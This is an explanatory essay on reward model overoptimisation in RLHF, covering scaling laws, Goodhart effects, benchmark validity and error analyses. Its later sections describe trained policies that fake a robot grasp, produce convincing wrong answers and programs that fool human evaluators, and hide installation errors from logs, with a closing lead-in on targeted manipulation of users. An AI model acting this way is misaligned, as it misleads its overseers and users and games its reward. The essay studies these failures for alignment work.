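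The same KL divergence corresponds to different amounts of optimisation under different methods. Reinforcement learning needed a much larger divergence than best-of-n to achieve a given gain, partly because some of the policy's changes increase the divergence without making answers better or worse. A developer therefore can't take a safe KL limit from best-of-n experiments and apply it to a reinforcement learning run. The two methods look more alike when true quality is plotted against the proxy score, although reinforcement learning starts with a larger gap between the two and reaches a higher peak in true quality.

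Gao and colleagues ran most of their reinforcement learning without a KL penalty. When they added penalties of different strengths, the gold score still depended only on how far the policy had moved. A stronger penalty made the run settle at a smaller distance, as early stopping would. Penalised policies earned a higher proxy reward at the same distance but no better gold score, so the penalty widened the gap between the two. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings. PPO's built-in limit on each update seemed to cause less overoptimisation than the explicit penalty, and they didn't know why.

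The formula for reinforcement learning also gives a prediction for repeated relabelling, in which developers stop at intervals, collect new comparisons on the current policy's answers, and train a new reward model. Suppose a policy covers a total distance d in k equal rounds. If α and β stay the same and distances add up across rounds, each round contributes (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)), and the k rounds together give

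R = d(α − β log d + β log k).

Splitting the same distance into k rounds adds β·d·log k to the gain from a single round. In the example, splitting the distance of 7.4 into four rounds would add about 2.05 to a gain of 1.48. The formula can't hold for large k, because quality would then grow without limit as the rounds got smaller. In later simulations with a gold model, *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) found that overoptimisation shrank from round to round, but the improvements began to level off after three rounds.

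### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In 2018, David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant divided the ways this can happen into four kinds, which Gao and colleagues used to interpret the two curves.

The regressional kind comes from noise. Suppose the proxy score is true quality plus an independent error, both follow bell curves, and both average zero. Among answers with proxy score s, average true quality is then

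s · Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error)).

If the error varies as much as true quality does, the fraction is one half. Answers that score 3 have an average true quality of 1.5, so half of any gain in the proxy is real. If the error has three times the variance, only a quarter is real. But the fraction is always positive, so with noise of this kind, a higher score still means better answers on average. (Errors that occasionally take enormous values can behave differently.) The gold scores in the experiments did fall, so something else must have caused the drop.

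Extremal effects arise when optimisation takes the policy outside the range of answers the reward model learned from. For example, longer answers might always have been better within that range. The reward model then extends the rule to lengths absent from its training data, where extra words no longer help. Unlike independent noise, this error grows as the policy moves further from that range, and it can outweigh the real improvement.

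Causal effects arise when a feature correlates with quality but doesn't cause it, as length often correlates with informativeness. Gao and colleagues expected these effects to look much like regressional ones in their experiments.

In the adversarial form of Goodhart's law, a policy actively manipulates its reward model. "Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" considers its own models too weak to do this, but warns that more capable systems might manage it and that its formulas could then break down.

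"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" attributes the difference between the proxy's slope and α mostly to regressional effects, and β mostly to extremal ones. On this reading, larger reward models have a lower β because they generalise better to unfamiliar answers. Relabelling would help only with the extremal part, since the gain predicted from it contains β but not α. The reading is plausible, but the experiments didn't vary the four kinds of Goodhart effect separately, and the curves don't establish that the effects divide so neatly between two constants.

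### What the gold model leaves out

The gold model is a network trained on human judgements, so it has biases too. In the riddle example, it scored the answer about a pothole slightly above "A sponge", which most people would call the right answer. If the proxy and the gold model share a weakness, a policy that exploits it will appear to be improving by both scores. They probably share some weaknesses, since both belong to the GPT-3 family and the proxies were trained directly on the gold model's choices. People's opinion of the answers could therefore have peaked before the gold score did.

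Labelling error would add to this in a real project, and Gao and colleagues call its absence from their experiments the main limitation of their work. The gold model that supplied their labels also never contradicted itself, whereas contractors often disagree.

The experiments also used one family of language models and mostly one set of prompts, although the curves looked similar on the question-answering data from WebGPT. I would trust the general shape of the curves more than any particular constant.

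### Later tests

In 2022, Anthropic used a different check that needs no gold model. Bai and colleagues split their human comparisons in half and trained a 52-billion-parameter reward model on each half. They then trained the policy against one reward model and scored it with both, as Lambert describes. If the score from the model used in training rises faster than the other score, the policy is exploiting something peculiar to that model.

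This test uses real human judgements, but it misses any error that both models share. If raters in both halves favoured flattering answers, both scores would rise as the policy learned to flatter. Both would also rise if the policy exploited a modelling error that networks of the same design tend to make. So although a growing gap between the scores is good evidence that training isn't going well, agreement between them is only weak evidence that it is.

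True quality can rise and then fall even without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues found this in 2024 in methods such as direct preference optimisation. *RePO* (2025) reports that, for a related method, the formula of Gao and colleagues fits well when GPT-4's verdicts on the answers replace the gold score. Because this method has no starting policy to measure distance from, the horizontal axis instead shows the average gap between the implied rewards of preferred and rejected answers. The fit suggests that the shape is fairly general, but the constants mean something different on this axis.

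Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, took up the question that Gao and colleagues had answered least clearly, namely how the peak depends on the number of comparisons. They started from a simplified model in which the true quality of each possible answer is an independent draw from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. They proved that a policy with KL divergence K, guided by M comparisons, can't gain more than

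σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where p is the share of all possible answers that suit a given prompt.

The best of m independent draws from a bell curve lies roughly √(2 log m) standard deviations above the average. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM suit the prompt, so the comparisons can't help the policy find anything much better than the best of those. A KL divergence of K allows a policy to select about as strongly as taking the best of e^K draws. The smaller of 2pM and e^K therefore determines the bound, and the paper recommends letting the KL limit grow with log(pM). With 300,000 comparisons and p at 1%, log(pM) is about 8, and ten times as many comparisons would add only 2.3.

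The theorem doesn't explain why quality falls, because its proof assumes a proxy that exactly equals each answer's expected true quality, given the comparisons. A policy's expected true quality then always equals its expected proxy score, so true quality can't fall while the proxy score rises, and optimising further would be useless but harmless. The fall that researchers observe must come from reward models that give some answers higher scores than the comparisons justify.

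The experiments used newer and larger models than those of 2022. The gold model was a reward model with 70 billion parameters, built on Llama 3.3. The proxies were Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each of 128 new prompts, the researchers drew 8,192 answers and found the value of n at which best-of-n gave the highest average gold score.

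The height of that peak grew in line with √(log M). For the smallest proxy, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation across ten amounts of data, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. Log M did almost as well, at 99.0%, and the difference between the two was clear only for larger proxies. Returns therefore diminish quickly. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √(log M) by only 40%.

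Aouad and colleagues also added noise to the labels, so that about a third contradicted the gold model's ranking. The pattern held, though the fit was looser, at roughly 95–96%. It also held when they reweighted the 8,192 answers by the exponential of their scores, which imitates the ideal solution of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. But they never trained a policy, and they used a gold model rather than people to judge the answers.

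Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, trained a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters against a proxy that had learned from just 3,000 comparisons. The gold score was the average of two Skywork reward models. After 600 steps of reinforcement learning, the proxy score exceeded the gold score by 0.68 to 0.71 standard deviations in all six runs. The answers had become heavily formatted. A typical one contained about 16 headings or bold phrases and as many list markers, and 39% of answers ended with a summary.

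A gap of this size shows that the proxy overstates the policy's quality, but not that quality has fallen, since ordinary noise would also produce a gap. The researchers didn't fit Gao and colleagues' formulas to their own runs, but they did test different KL penalty strengths in runs where they changed the reward model partway through training. The policies initially responded the same way at every strength, and the penalty affected only where they levelled off. This broadly fits the 2022 finding that a KL penalty works like early stopping.

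In experiments from 2022 by Pan and colleagues, more capable systems showed a wider gap between proxy and true reward. Gao and colleagues, by contrast, found similar gaps for their two policies of different sizes. The settings differ too much for one result to overturn the other, but Pan and colleagues' result is a reason not to assume that larger policies exploit a reward model no better than smaller ones.

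## Why accuracy on comparisons does not guarantee a good policy

Training a policy costs far more than scoring a few thousand answers, so developers want to know beforehand whether a reward model is good enough to train against. They usually test its accuracy by keeping some comparisons out of the training data and counting how often the reward model scores the preferred answer higher. The result is hard to interpret when raters disagree, as the InstructGPT contractors did on more than a quarter of pairs. Benchmarks reduce this problem by using answers that differ in ways people or programs can verify.

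### Benchmarks for reward models

The first widely used benchmark was *RewardBench* (2024). Each item has a prompt, a better answer and a worse one, and the items cover chat, reasoning and safety. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports that it contains 2,985 prompts and that many of the pairs came from existing chatbot tests. By 2025, good reward models scored close to 90%.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor to RewardBench, with 1,865 items. One of the team's own reward models scored 89% on the old benchmark and 70% on the new one. Most items have one right answer and three wrong ones, and a reward model succeeds only if it gives the right answer the highest score, so guessing succeeds 25% of the time. A reward model that scored the right answer above any given wrong one 90% of the time would succeed on about 73% of these items if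 its mistakes were independent. About 70% of the prompts are unpublished questions that people had put to chatbots, so they are unlikely to be in reward models' training data.

The last column of the table shows the results of Skywork-Reward-V2 with 8 billion parameters, the highest-scoring model that Malik and colleagues list.

| Domain | Items | What the right answer does | Who or what decides | Top model |
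|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Avoids factual errors | Two language models, which must agree | 84.6% |
| Precise instructions | 160 | Obeys a constraint, such as not using the letter u | A program | 66.3% |
| Maths | 183 | Reaches the correct result | A majority of models' answers, then a manual check | 77.6% |
| Safety | 450 | Refuses or complies as appropriate | GPT-4o with written rubrics, then a manual check | 96.7% |
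| Focus | 495 | Answers the question asked | Wrong answers respond to an altered prompt | 98.4% |
| Ties | 102 | Gives any of several equally good answers | The researchers | 81.2% |

The Ties items include requests such as "Name a color of the rainbow", which has seven right answers. A reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one, and the gap between the scores of right and wrong answers should exceed the spread of scores among the right answers. If a reward model strongly preferred "red" to "green", a policy trained against it would learn to answer "red" every time.

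The top model averages 84.1% over the six domains. In 2026, a model from the same series failed Fein and colleagues' padding test while it led the leaderboard. The factuality score may also be too high. Malik and colleagues produced more than half of that domain's answers by telling a language model to make subtle mistakes, and reward models caught these more easily than mistakes that language models made on their own.

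### How well the scores predict results

Malik and colleagues first tested whether a reward model's benchmark score predicts its results in best-of-n. The supervised fine-tuned version of Tulu 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters built on Llama 3.1, generated 16 answers to each question in seven tests of maths, coding, knowledge and instruction following. Each of 113 reward models then selected the answer it scored highest for each question. The correlation between a reward model's benchmark score and the average quality of the answers it selected was 0.87. The researchers deliberately used a fairly weak model to generate the answers because stronger models got so many of their 16 answers right that the choice among them mattered little.

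Reinforcement learning gave a different result. The researchers trained the same Tulu model with PPO against 17 of the reward models and measured its average score on nine tasks, which was 54.1 before training.

| Reward models | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine built on Tulu, trained on Tulu's comparisons (three also on Skywork's) | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
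| Three built on Tulu, trained with flipped labels | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Two built on Tulu, trained only on Skywork's comparisons | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Three built on Llama 3.1 Instruct | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

(The last two columns average different sets of tasks, so they shouldn't be compared with each other.)

Across all 17 reward models, the correlation between the benchmark score and the PPO result is about 0.72, but this depends on three models that the researchers deliberately spoiled. Without those three, the correlation is about −0.72, although the benchmark score's correlation with the best-of-16 result is still about 0.66. So the benchmark identifies very bad reward models, but among the acceptable ones in this experiment, those with higher scores tended to produce worse policies under PPO.

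The three Llama-based reward models were the best at choosing among 16 answers from the model that PPO started from, so they could rank the starting policy's answers well, at least on the test questions. Yet PPO against them barely improved the policy. They may have ranked the policy's answers less well once training had changed those answers, or their rankings may have stayed good while the gaps between their scores were unsuitable for training. A record of the proxy reward would help to distinguish these explanations, because a steep rise would suggest exploitation and a nearly flat curve would suggest slow learning.

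Malik and colleagues emphasise that a reward model should share its lineage with the policy. Tulu and Llama Instruct come from the same pretrained model and differ only in their later tuning, so even a modest mismatch seems to matter. They advise developers to apply the recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own model instead of downloading the finished one. Their PPO figures come from the best checkpoint of several runs, which would hide any later decline from overoptimisation.

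Other benchmarks wouldn't have solved the problem, because scores on four of them correlated at 0.89 to 0.97 with RewardBench 2 scores for the same 17 reward models. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* had already reported that, among top models, a higher score on the original RewardBench went with worse results after training.

Later studies also found that accuracy on general benchmarks only weakly predicts how well the resulting policies perform. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) describes another set of 17 reward models, each used to train the same Tulu model by reinforcement learning. Accuracy on M-RewardBench, a multilingual version of RewardBench, explained less than 10% of the variation in the resulting policies, while accuracy on the paper's own cultural awareness benchmark explained more than 60%. *Personalized RewardBench*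 (2026) reports a similar advantage for a benchmark of individual users' preferences, with both best-of-n and PPO. Developers have an interest in showing that their own benchmarks work, but a test plausibly predicts better when its items resemble the intended use.

In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied reward models that write out their reasons before choosing an answer. Two of these had accuracies of 87.9% and 88.5% on RewardBench 2. (The researchers had split each item into pairs, so guessing would score 50% and these figures aren't comparable with the 84.1% above.) When they trained a policy against each, the reward rose steadily in both runs, but the policy trained against the slightly more accurate reward model collapsed while the other kept improving. Across all the reward models they tried, the correlation between accuracy and policy quality was 0.38, but that number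 is very uncertain because they tried only a handful, several of which they had trained themselves. The collapse is more informative, although it comes from a single pair of runs.

### The same answer in other words

An accuracy test checks each answer in only one wording. A reward model should give nearly the same score to "Reno lies further west, at about 120 degrees" and "At roughly 120 degrees, Reno is the more westerly", and both should score higher than the wrong answer that Los Angeles is further west.

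*reWordBench* (2025) tests reward models on RewardBench items changed in ways that preserve their meaning or at least the correct ranking. The changes include paraphrases and typing errors, and some apply only to code, maths or safety prompts. All the top RewardBench models tested were brittle under these changes. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025), which uses the same test, describes the drops in accuracy as large even for minor edits. Language models wrote the paraphrases, and the researchers checked only a small sample, so some of the drop may reflect real changes in meaning.

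A reward model that ranks most pairs correctly can still favour wrong answers during training, because the policy can choose its wording freely. Suppose a right answer scores 0.8 points higher on average than a wrong one, and rewording either moves its score at random with a standard deviation of 0.5. A test with one wording of each answer would rank the pair correctly about 87% of the time. But the best of 16 wordings of the wrong answer would score about 0.9 points above that answer's average, and so beat a typical wording of the right answer.

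reWordBench reports that a form of regularisation, an extra constraint during training, made reward models more consistent. Using these models for alignment also led to better outputs, as judged by language models. This is some evidence that brittleness harms policies as well as benchmark scores, though people might have judged the outputs differently.

### Small average errors in the wrong place

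A benchmark score is an average over a fixed set of answers, while strong optimisation pushes the policy towards answers that the reward model's training data barely covered, according to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri et al., 2024) analyses how a reward model's error can therefore be low on average over the training data but large on the answers that an optimised policy gives.

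Suppose the test answers come from the starting policy π₀, and the reward model's average error on them, ignoring signs, is ε. For any other policy π that gives only answers π₀ can also give,

average error under π ≤ ε · max π(y)/π₀(y).

Training can multiply the reward model's average error by at most the largest factor by which it has raised any answer's probability. For best-of-n, this factor is at most n, so if the average error on the starting policy's answers is ε, the average error on the chosen answers is at most nε. For example, if ε is 0.005, best-of-16 can raise the average error to at most 0.08. This limit may be one reason why benchmarks predict the results of best-of-n better than those of reinforcement learning.

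With reinforcement learning, the factor can be very large. Suppose 99.9% of the starting policy's answers to a prompt are ordinary, with a true quality of 0 and a reward-model score of 0. The other 0.1% are faulty, with a true quality of −2 and a score of 3. The reward model's average error is only 0.005, and it ranks about 0.2% of random pairs incorrectly.

| Method | Share of faulty answers | Mean true quality |
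|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 0.1% | −0.002 |
| Best-of-16 | 1.6% | −0.03 |
| Best-of-1,000 | 63% | −1.26 |
| Ideal policy with a KL penalty, β = 3 | 89% | −1.78 |

Best-of-n is safer here only because developers rarely draw a thousand answers.

A low enough average error before training does guarantee a good result. For the ideal policy with a KL penalty, training can multiply that error by at most exp(β · range of scores), which in this example is e⁹, or about 8,100. To be sure of an average error below 0.1 after training, developers would need one below about 0.000012 before it. A benchmark of a few thousand items couldn't establish that, because faults this rare might never appear in it.

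The argument shows what can happen when the average error is low, not what usually happens. If the answers the reward model misjudges have low scores, training makes them rarer and the average error falls. But developers can't count on this drop, because training favours overrated answers.

### Errors with heavy tails

If a reward model's errors follow a bell curve and are independent of an answer's true quality, higher-scoring answers are still better on average. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that this may not hold when extreme errors are more common than in a bell curve.

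They call a distribution heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than every exponential e^(−tx) with t > 0. Incomes and financial returns are often modelled this way. Suppose the chance that an answer's error exceeds x is 1/x³ for large x. A policy could then raise its average proxy reward by at least 10 points by giving answers with errors above some threshold slightly more often. The cost in KL divergence falls as the threshold rises:

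| Error above | Starting probability | New probability | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in a million | 10% | 1.06 |
| 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1% | 0.15 |
| 10,000 | 1 in a trillion | 0.1% | 0.02 |

Raising an event's probability from q to a much larger a requires a KL divergence of roughly a · log(a/q). Each step down the table makes a ten times smaller while the logarithm grows only slowly, so the KL divergence falls. The average gain stays the same because the reward from each such answer grows tenfold. If the errors instead follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, gaining 10 points requires a KL divergence of at least 50.

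Kwa and colleagues prove the general result for any heavy-tailed proxy reward with a finite mean. For any target average proxy reward and any limit on KL divergence from the starting policy, however small, some policy meets both. If true quality is not heavy-tailed, a policy that close to the starting one can't have a much higher average true quality, so its high proxy reward is almost entirely error. This part of the argument doesn't require error and quality to be independent.

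The same problem can also occur without a KL penalty, in a simpler method that accepts only answers whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold. If the error is independent of true quality and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average quality of the accepted answers returns to the starting average as the threshold rises.

When error and quality are both light-tailed and independent, and quality has no upper limit, the result is the opposite. Weakening the KL penalty raises the average true quality of the ideal policy without limit. Independence is essential here. In one of the paper's examples, quality follows a standard bell curve. The reward model scores very good and very bad answers exactly right, but for answers with quality between −1 and 1, it adds noise with a standard deviation of 2. The noise averages zero at every level of quality, so the reward model isn't biased towards any of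 them. Yet an extremely high score nearly always comes from a lucky mediocre answer. As the threshold rises, the average quality of accepted answers approaches 1 instead of growing without limit. (The paper gives the limit as 0, but within the noisy range, better answers need less luck to pass the threshold.)

The researchers then looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. Both scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and the larger one, Starling, also scored 16,000 short texts written by a Llama chat model. The scores mostly looked like bell curves. It was unclear whether Starling's scores for random tokens had heavy tails, but the Llama texts are closer to what a policy would produce.

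Random samples rarely contain extreme values, so Kwa and colleagues also used a search algorithm to find token sequences that Starling would score highly. The best one scored only about 2.2, and the Llama model would almost never write it. A policy that used it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 and gain less than 0.03 points of reward.

These results suggest that the two reward models don't have the heavy tails that the theorem requires. But the test measures scores rather than errors, and a stronger search might find higher scores. The theorem also shows only that harmful policies exist close to the starting point, not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think the reward and the divergence are more likely to grow together under an ordinary KL penalty.

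The findings of Kwa and colleagues do not explain the overoptimisation that Gao and colleagues measured, because light-tailed errors that are independent of quality should not make true quality fall. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that errors depend on quality, perhaps because the features that mislead a reward model also make answers worse. For example, padding an answer with repetition could mislead the reward model and make the answer worse.

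### Accurate scores that barely differ

A reward model can rank every pair correctly and still work poorly for training, because accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, while reinforcement learning also depends on the gaps between them.

Suppose the policy has a separate adjustable number, called a logit, for each answer, and a higher logit makes that answer more likely. Without a KL penalty, the basic policy-gradient update changes the logit of answer y in proportion to

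π(y) · (r(y) − average r).

If the policy's likely answers all score nearly the same, the second factor is close to zero for each of them and the policy hardly changes.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, measure this separation by the reward variance, which is the variance of the scores over the policy's own answers to a prompt. It equals half the average squared gap between the scores of two independently drawn answers. They prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least

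constant · (average reward variance)^(−1/3),

where the average is over the training prompts at the start. If the variance is 1,000 times smaller, this minimum time is ten times longer. The bound applies to the true reward as well as the proxy, and the constant depends on such things as the desired gain, the KL penalty and the maximum length of an answer. The proof also shows that when the variance is low, the gradient can't grow quickly, so training can't soon escape from the flat region.

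In an example with three possible answers, A is good, B is mediocre and C is bad. The starting policy gives A and B almost equally often and C only once in 10,000 tries.

| | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model 1 | 0.51 | 0.50 | −1 | 3 of 3 |
| Reward model 2 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 2 of 3 |

Suppose a prompt has three responses, A, B and C, in order from best to worst. Reward model 1 ranks all three correctly, but it scores A only 0.01 points above B. Reward model 2 wrongly ranks C above B, but it scores A 2 points above B, so the policy shifts from B to A about 200 times as fast. The error about C does little harm because A still has the highest score. Dividing each prompt's scores by their spread would remove most of reward model 1's disadvantage, but it would also magnify any noise in the scores.

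Razin and colleagues also prove that training on a perfectly accurate reward model can raise true quality arbitrarily more slowly than training on one that ranks almost every pair wrongly. This result assumes a policy with a separate logit for every possible answer, whereas the bound on training time also covers ordinary language models. Both results assume infinitely small training steps and exact gradients, while real training estimates gradients from samples. They report that experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters agreed with the theory, and that in some cases training on a proxy with high variance worked better than training on the true reward.

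The reward variance depends on the policy as well as the reward model. A reward model that separates nonsense from sense but scores all sensible answers alike would quickly improve a policy that often writes nonsense, but would barely improve a competent one. No single ranking of reward models can therefore be right for every policy. This fits the finding by Malik and colleagues that lineage matters, although they didn't test this explanation.

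When a reward model's scores are wrong, high variance in those scores makes the policy learn the wrong behaviour faster. A developer who sees little progress under a low-variance reward model has wasted computation but may still have a sound policy.

### What a useful check would contain

A check before training can rule out very bad reward models. To find the errors that training will exploit, developers need to test the reward model on answers from the policy they are training, since the reward model will score answers like these during training. Developers can also use this test to see whether the scores differ enough for the policy to learn from them.

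Developers need to repeat checks during training, because a behaviour may be too rare to notice at the start and become more common later. To have a 95% chance of seeing a behaviour at least once, they need to check about 3,000 answers if it appears in 0.1% of them, 300 if it appears in 1%, and 60 if it appears in 5%. In the earlier example, repeated checks of 300 answers would probably miss the faulty answers at first but catch them once they exceeded 1% of all answers.

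Best-of-n sampling can reveal the problem before any reinforcement learning. In that example, 63% of the answers that score highest out of a thousand draws are faulty, so checking ten such answers would almost certainly turn up a faulty one. This takes 10,000 draws but only ten human judgements. It can still miss faults that appear only after training changes the policy.

People should judge at least some of these answers, without seeing the scores. A second reward model or a language model is cheaper, but it may share the first reward model's errors. The judges could compare answers from the current policy with answers from an earlier checkpoint. If the proxy reward has risen but people no longer prefer the newer answers, the developers have a reason to stop training or collect new comparisons. With 500 comparisons, the margin of error on the share preferring the newer answers is about four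 percentage points, so a check of this size can detect only a clear decline.

Even repeated human checks can detect only faults that the judges notice.

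## When the policy learns to mislead the human judges

In one of the 2017 experiments, people taught a simulated robot hand to grasp an object by judging videos of its attempts. The policy learned to place the hand between the camera and the object, so that the hand only appeared to be holding it. OpenAI solved this problem by adding thick white lines to the scene as visual cues for the judges.

A reward model that predicted these judges perfectly would have scored the fake grasp as highly as a real one, no matter how many comparisons it had learned from. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* groups camera tricks with rewriting software tests and tampering with logs, because in each case the policy alters the evidence its overseers rely on.

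A policy that misleads human judges is harder to catch than one that pads its answers or misuses jargon. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) point out in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that when a policy exploits only the reward model, people who read its answers can recognise them as bad and reject them. When the policy also learns to convince people that bad answers are good, the developers' own checks will show an improvement. One known way to do this is to exploit raters' preference for answers that agree with them, but policies may learn others that nobody has thought to look for.

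### Wrong answers that look right

Wen and colleagues tested whether RLHF produces such behaviour when nobody encourages it. They used two tasks with known correct answers, so they could compare what people believed with what was true. The first was QuALITY, a set of questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens, where the policy had to choose between two answers and argue for its choice. The second was APPS, a set of programming problems with an average of 34 unit tests each. A unit test checks a program's output for a given input, and a program counts as correct only if it passes all the tests for its problem.

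The policies were language models with 7 billion parameters, trained with PPO. For the questions, the researchers used two reward models. One had learned from people who had unlimited time to judge answers to similar questions. The other had learned from votes on Chatbot Arena, a public website where users compare the answers of two chatbots.

There were too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model, so the policy instead earned its reward if its program passed the two easiest tests for the problem. This rule was based on a pilot study in which evaluators checked programs with an average of 2.4 simple tests.

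The researchers then had people judge outputs from before and after training, without telling them which was which. Thirty-five native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, judged the answers to questions and had three minutes for each. Ten students with Python experience judged the programs. They had ten minutes for each and could write and run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

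Training barely changed how often the outputs were correct, but it changed the judgements a lot:

| | Questions, reward from untimed judges | Questions, reward from Chatbot Arena | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in human approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Evaluators' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| False-positive rate | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

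The false-positive rate is the share of wrong outputs that evaluators accepted, counted only on problems the policy got wrong both before and after training.

An error rate of 58.5% on a choice between two options is worse than tossing a coin. Evaluators in that experiment also seem to have become worse at recognising correct answers, because their error rate rose by 15.6 points while the share of answers they approved rose by only 6. If correctness had stayed the same, wrongly approved answers would have risen by about 11 percentage points as a share of all answers, and wrongly rejected ones by about 5.

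The evaluators' comments suggest how the outputs misled them. Before training, the policy often supported a wrong answer with irrelevant evidence, or switched from defending one answer to defending the other. After training, its arguments were more consistent, and its invented quotations and statistics were more believable. Its programs became harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more complicated control flow, so evaluators relied more on their own tests. In one example, a wrong program from the trained policy passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the official ones. The untrained policy's wrong program passed more of the official tests (58.3%), but wrong programs from that policy typically failed the evaluator's first test.

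Evaluators spent slightly longer on programs from the trained policy (558 seconds, compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them, so laziness doesn't explain the result. Between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the experiment, made more errors after the policy was trained, so the result isn't due to a few gullible people either. Wen and colleagues also trained policies on the true reward. These policies gave more correct outputs, and their wrong outputs misled people far less often. This is good evidence that the flawed reward, rather than reinforcement learning itself, caused the damage.

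It is less clear how far the result extends to other judges. Most people would need about 15 minutes to read a 5,000-token passage, so evaluators with three minutes had to take much of each argument on trust. Wen and colleagues reply that real feedback often comes from untrained, anonymous users who spend about a minute on a judgement. The programming experiment had only ten evaluators, and the rise in their error rates was only just statistically significant (p = 0.049).

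The researchers chose a reward for the programming experiment that ignored most of the tests, but this choice doesn't seem to have built in the result. The reward agreed with human evaluators almost as well as they agreed with one another (a correlation of 0.59 compared with 0.63). The experiment therefore comes close to training a policy against an accurate copy of its judges, and the policy mainly exploited the judges' own habit of writing a few easy tests. The question-answering experiments are harder to interpret, because errors in the reward models could have contributed to the results.

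A policy can learn to mislead human judges without having any notion of a judge. A policy rewarded for passing easy tests tends to pass other easy tests, including those written by people who weren't involved in its training.

### Judges who see only part of the work

Even a careful judge may not see everything that matters. For example, a user who asks a chatbot to search the web usually sees the answer but not the pages it came from. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses what RLHF does in such cases.

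In this model, the judge sees a record of what the policy did, forms a belief about what happened, and estimates how good the outcome was. The judge's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, applied to these estimates instead of the true quality. With unlimited comparisons, the reward model then learns the judge's estimates exactly, up to a constant, so there is no modelling error.

Let Q be a policy's average true quality and S its average score, which equals the judge's average estimate. Let O be the average amount by which the judge overestimates outcomes, counting zero whenever there is no overestimate, and let U be the same for underestimates. Then

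S − Q = O − U.

Suppose training finds a policy with the highest possible S, and this policy has a higher S but a lower Q than the truly best policy. S − Q must then be larger for the trained policy, so O is higher or U is lower. Lang and colleagues call a rise in both O and S *deceptive inflation*, because the policy looks better by causing more overestimates. They call a fall in both U and Q *overjustification*, because the policy gives up real quality to make its work more visible. They prove that the trained policy must show at least one of the two if what the judge sees depends only on what happened, not on chance.

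One of their examples is an assistant that installs software on a user's computer, while the judge reads only the log. The assistant can install a package normally, install it with error messages suppressed, or skip it. Suppose that installation succeeds half the time and that the outcomes have the following true quality (the numbers here are invented for illustration):

| Behaviour | If installation succeeds | If installation fails | Average true quality | Average score |
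|---|---|---|---|---|
| Install normally | 6, log reports success | −4, log reports an error | 1 | 1 |
| Install with errors hidden | 6, log reports success | −5, log is silent | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Skip the package | 0, log is silent | 0, log is silent | 0 | −1 |

The scores assume a judge who sees a silent log and thinks there is a 20% chance that the assistant hid a failure and an 80% chance that it skipped the package. The judge therefore scores silence at −1. A hidden failure is worth −5 but gets −1, while an honest error message gets −4. Training would teach the assistant to hide its errors, even though installing the package normally is better. In this example, honesty would get the higher score only if the judge were more than 80% sure that silence meant a hidden failure.

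Too much suspicion causes a different problem. Suppose a second package installs successfully 90% of the time, and the normal log is silent after a success. A silent success is worth 6, a success with a long, tedious log is worth 5, and a failure, which always produces an error message, is worth −4. Installing quietly is best, with an average quality of 5.0. But if the judge thinks there is only a 50% chance that silence means success rather than a skipped package, quiet installation scores 2.3 and the long log scores 4.1, so the assistant learns to produce long logs.

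If the judge trusts silence more than about 68% of the time, the result is even worse, because skipping the package then scores highest. Skipping produces the same silence as a successful installation, with no risk of an error message. No level of trust makes quiet installation score highest.

Lang and colleagues trained policies with simulated judges on versions of these two tasks and found switching points close to those their theory predicted. The analysis also covers direct preference optimisation, because its implied reward comes from the same judgements. The gap between score and quality would disappear if the judge knew exactly how the policy behaves and reasoned perfectly from that knowledge, but a real judge doesn't have that knowledge in advance.

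### Treating users differently

A policy usually has little information about the individual paid contractors who rate its responses, so it can only learn what works on them on average. Users who rate their own conversations reveal much more about themselves. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) studied what a policy does with that information.

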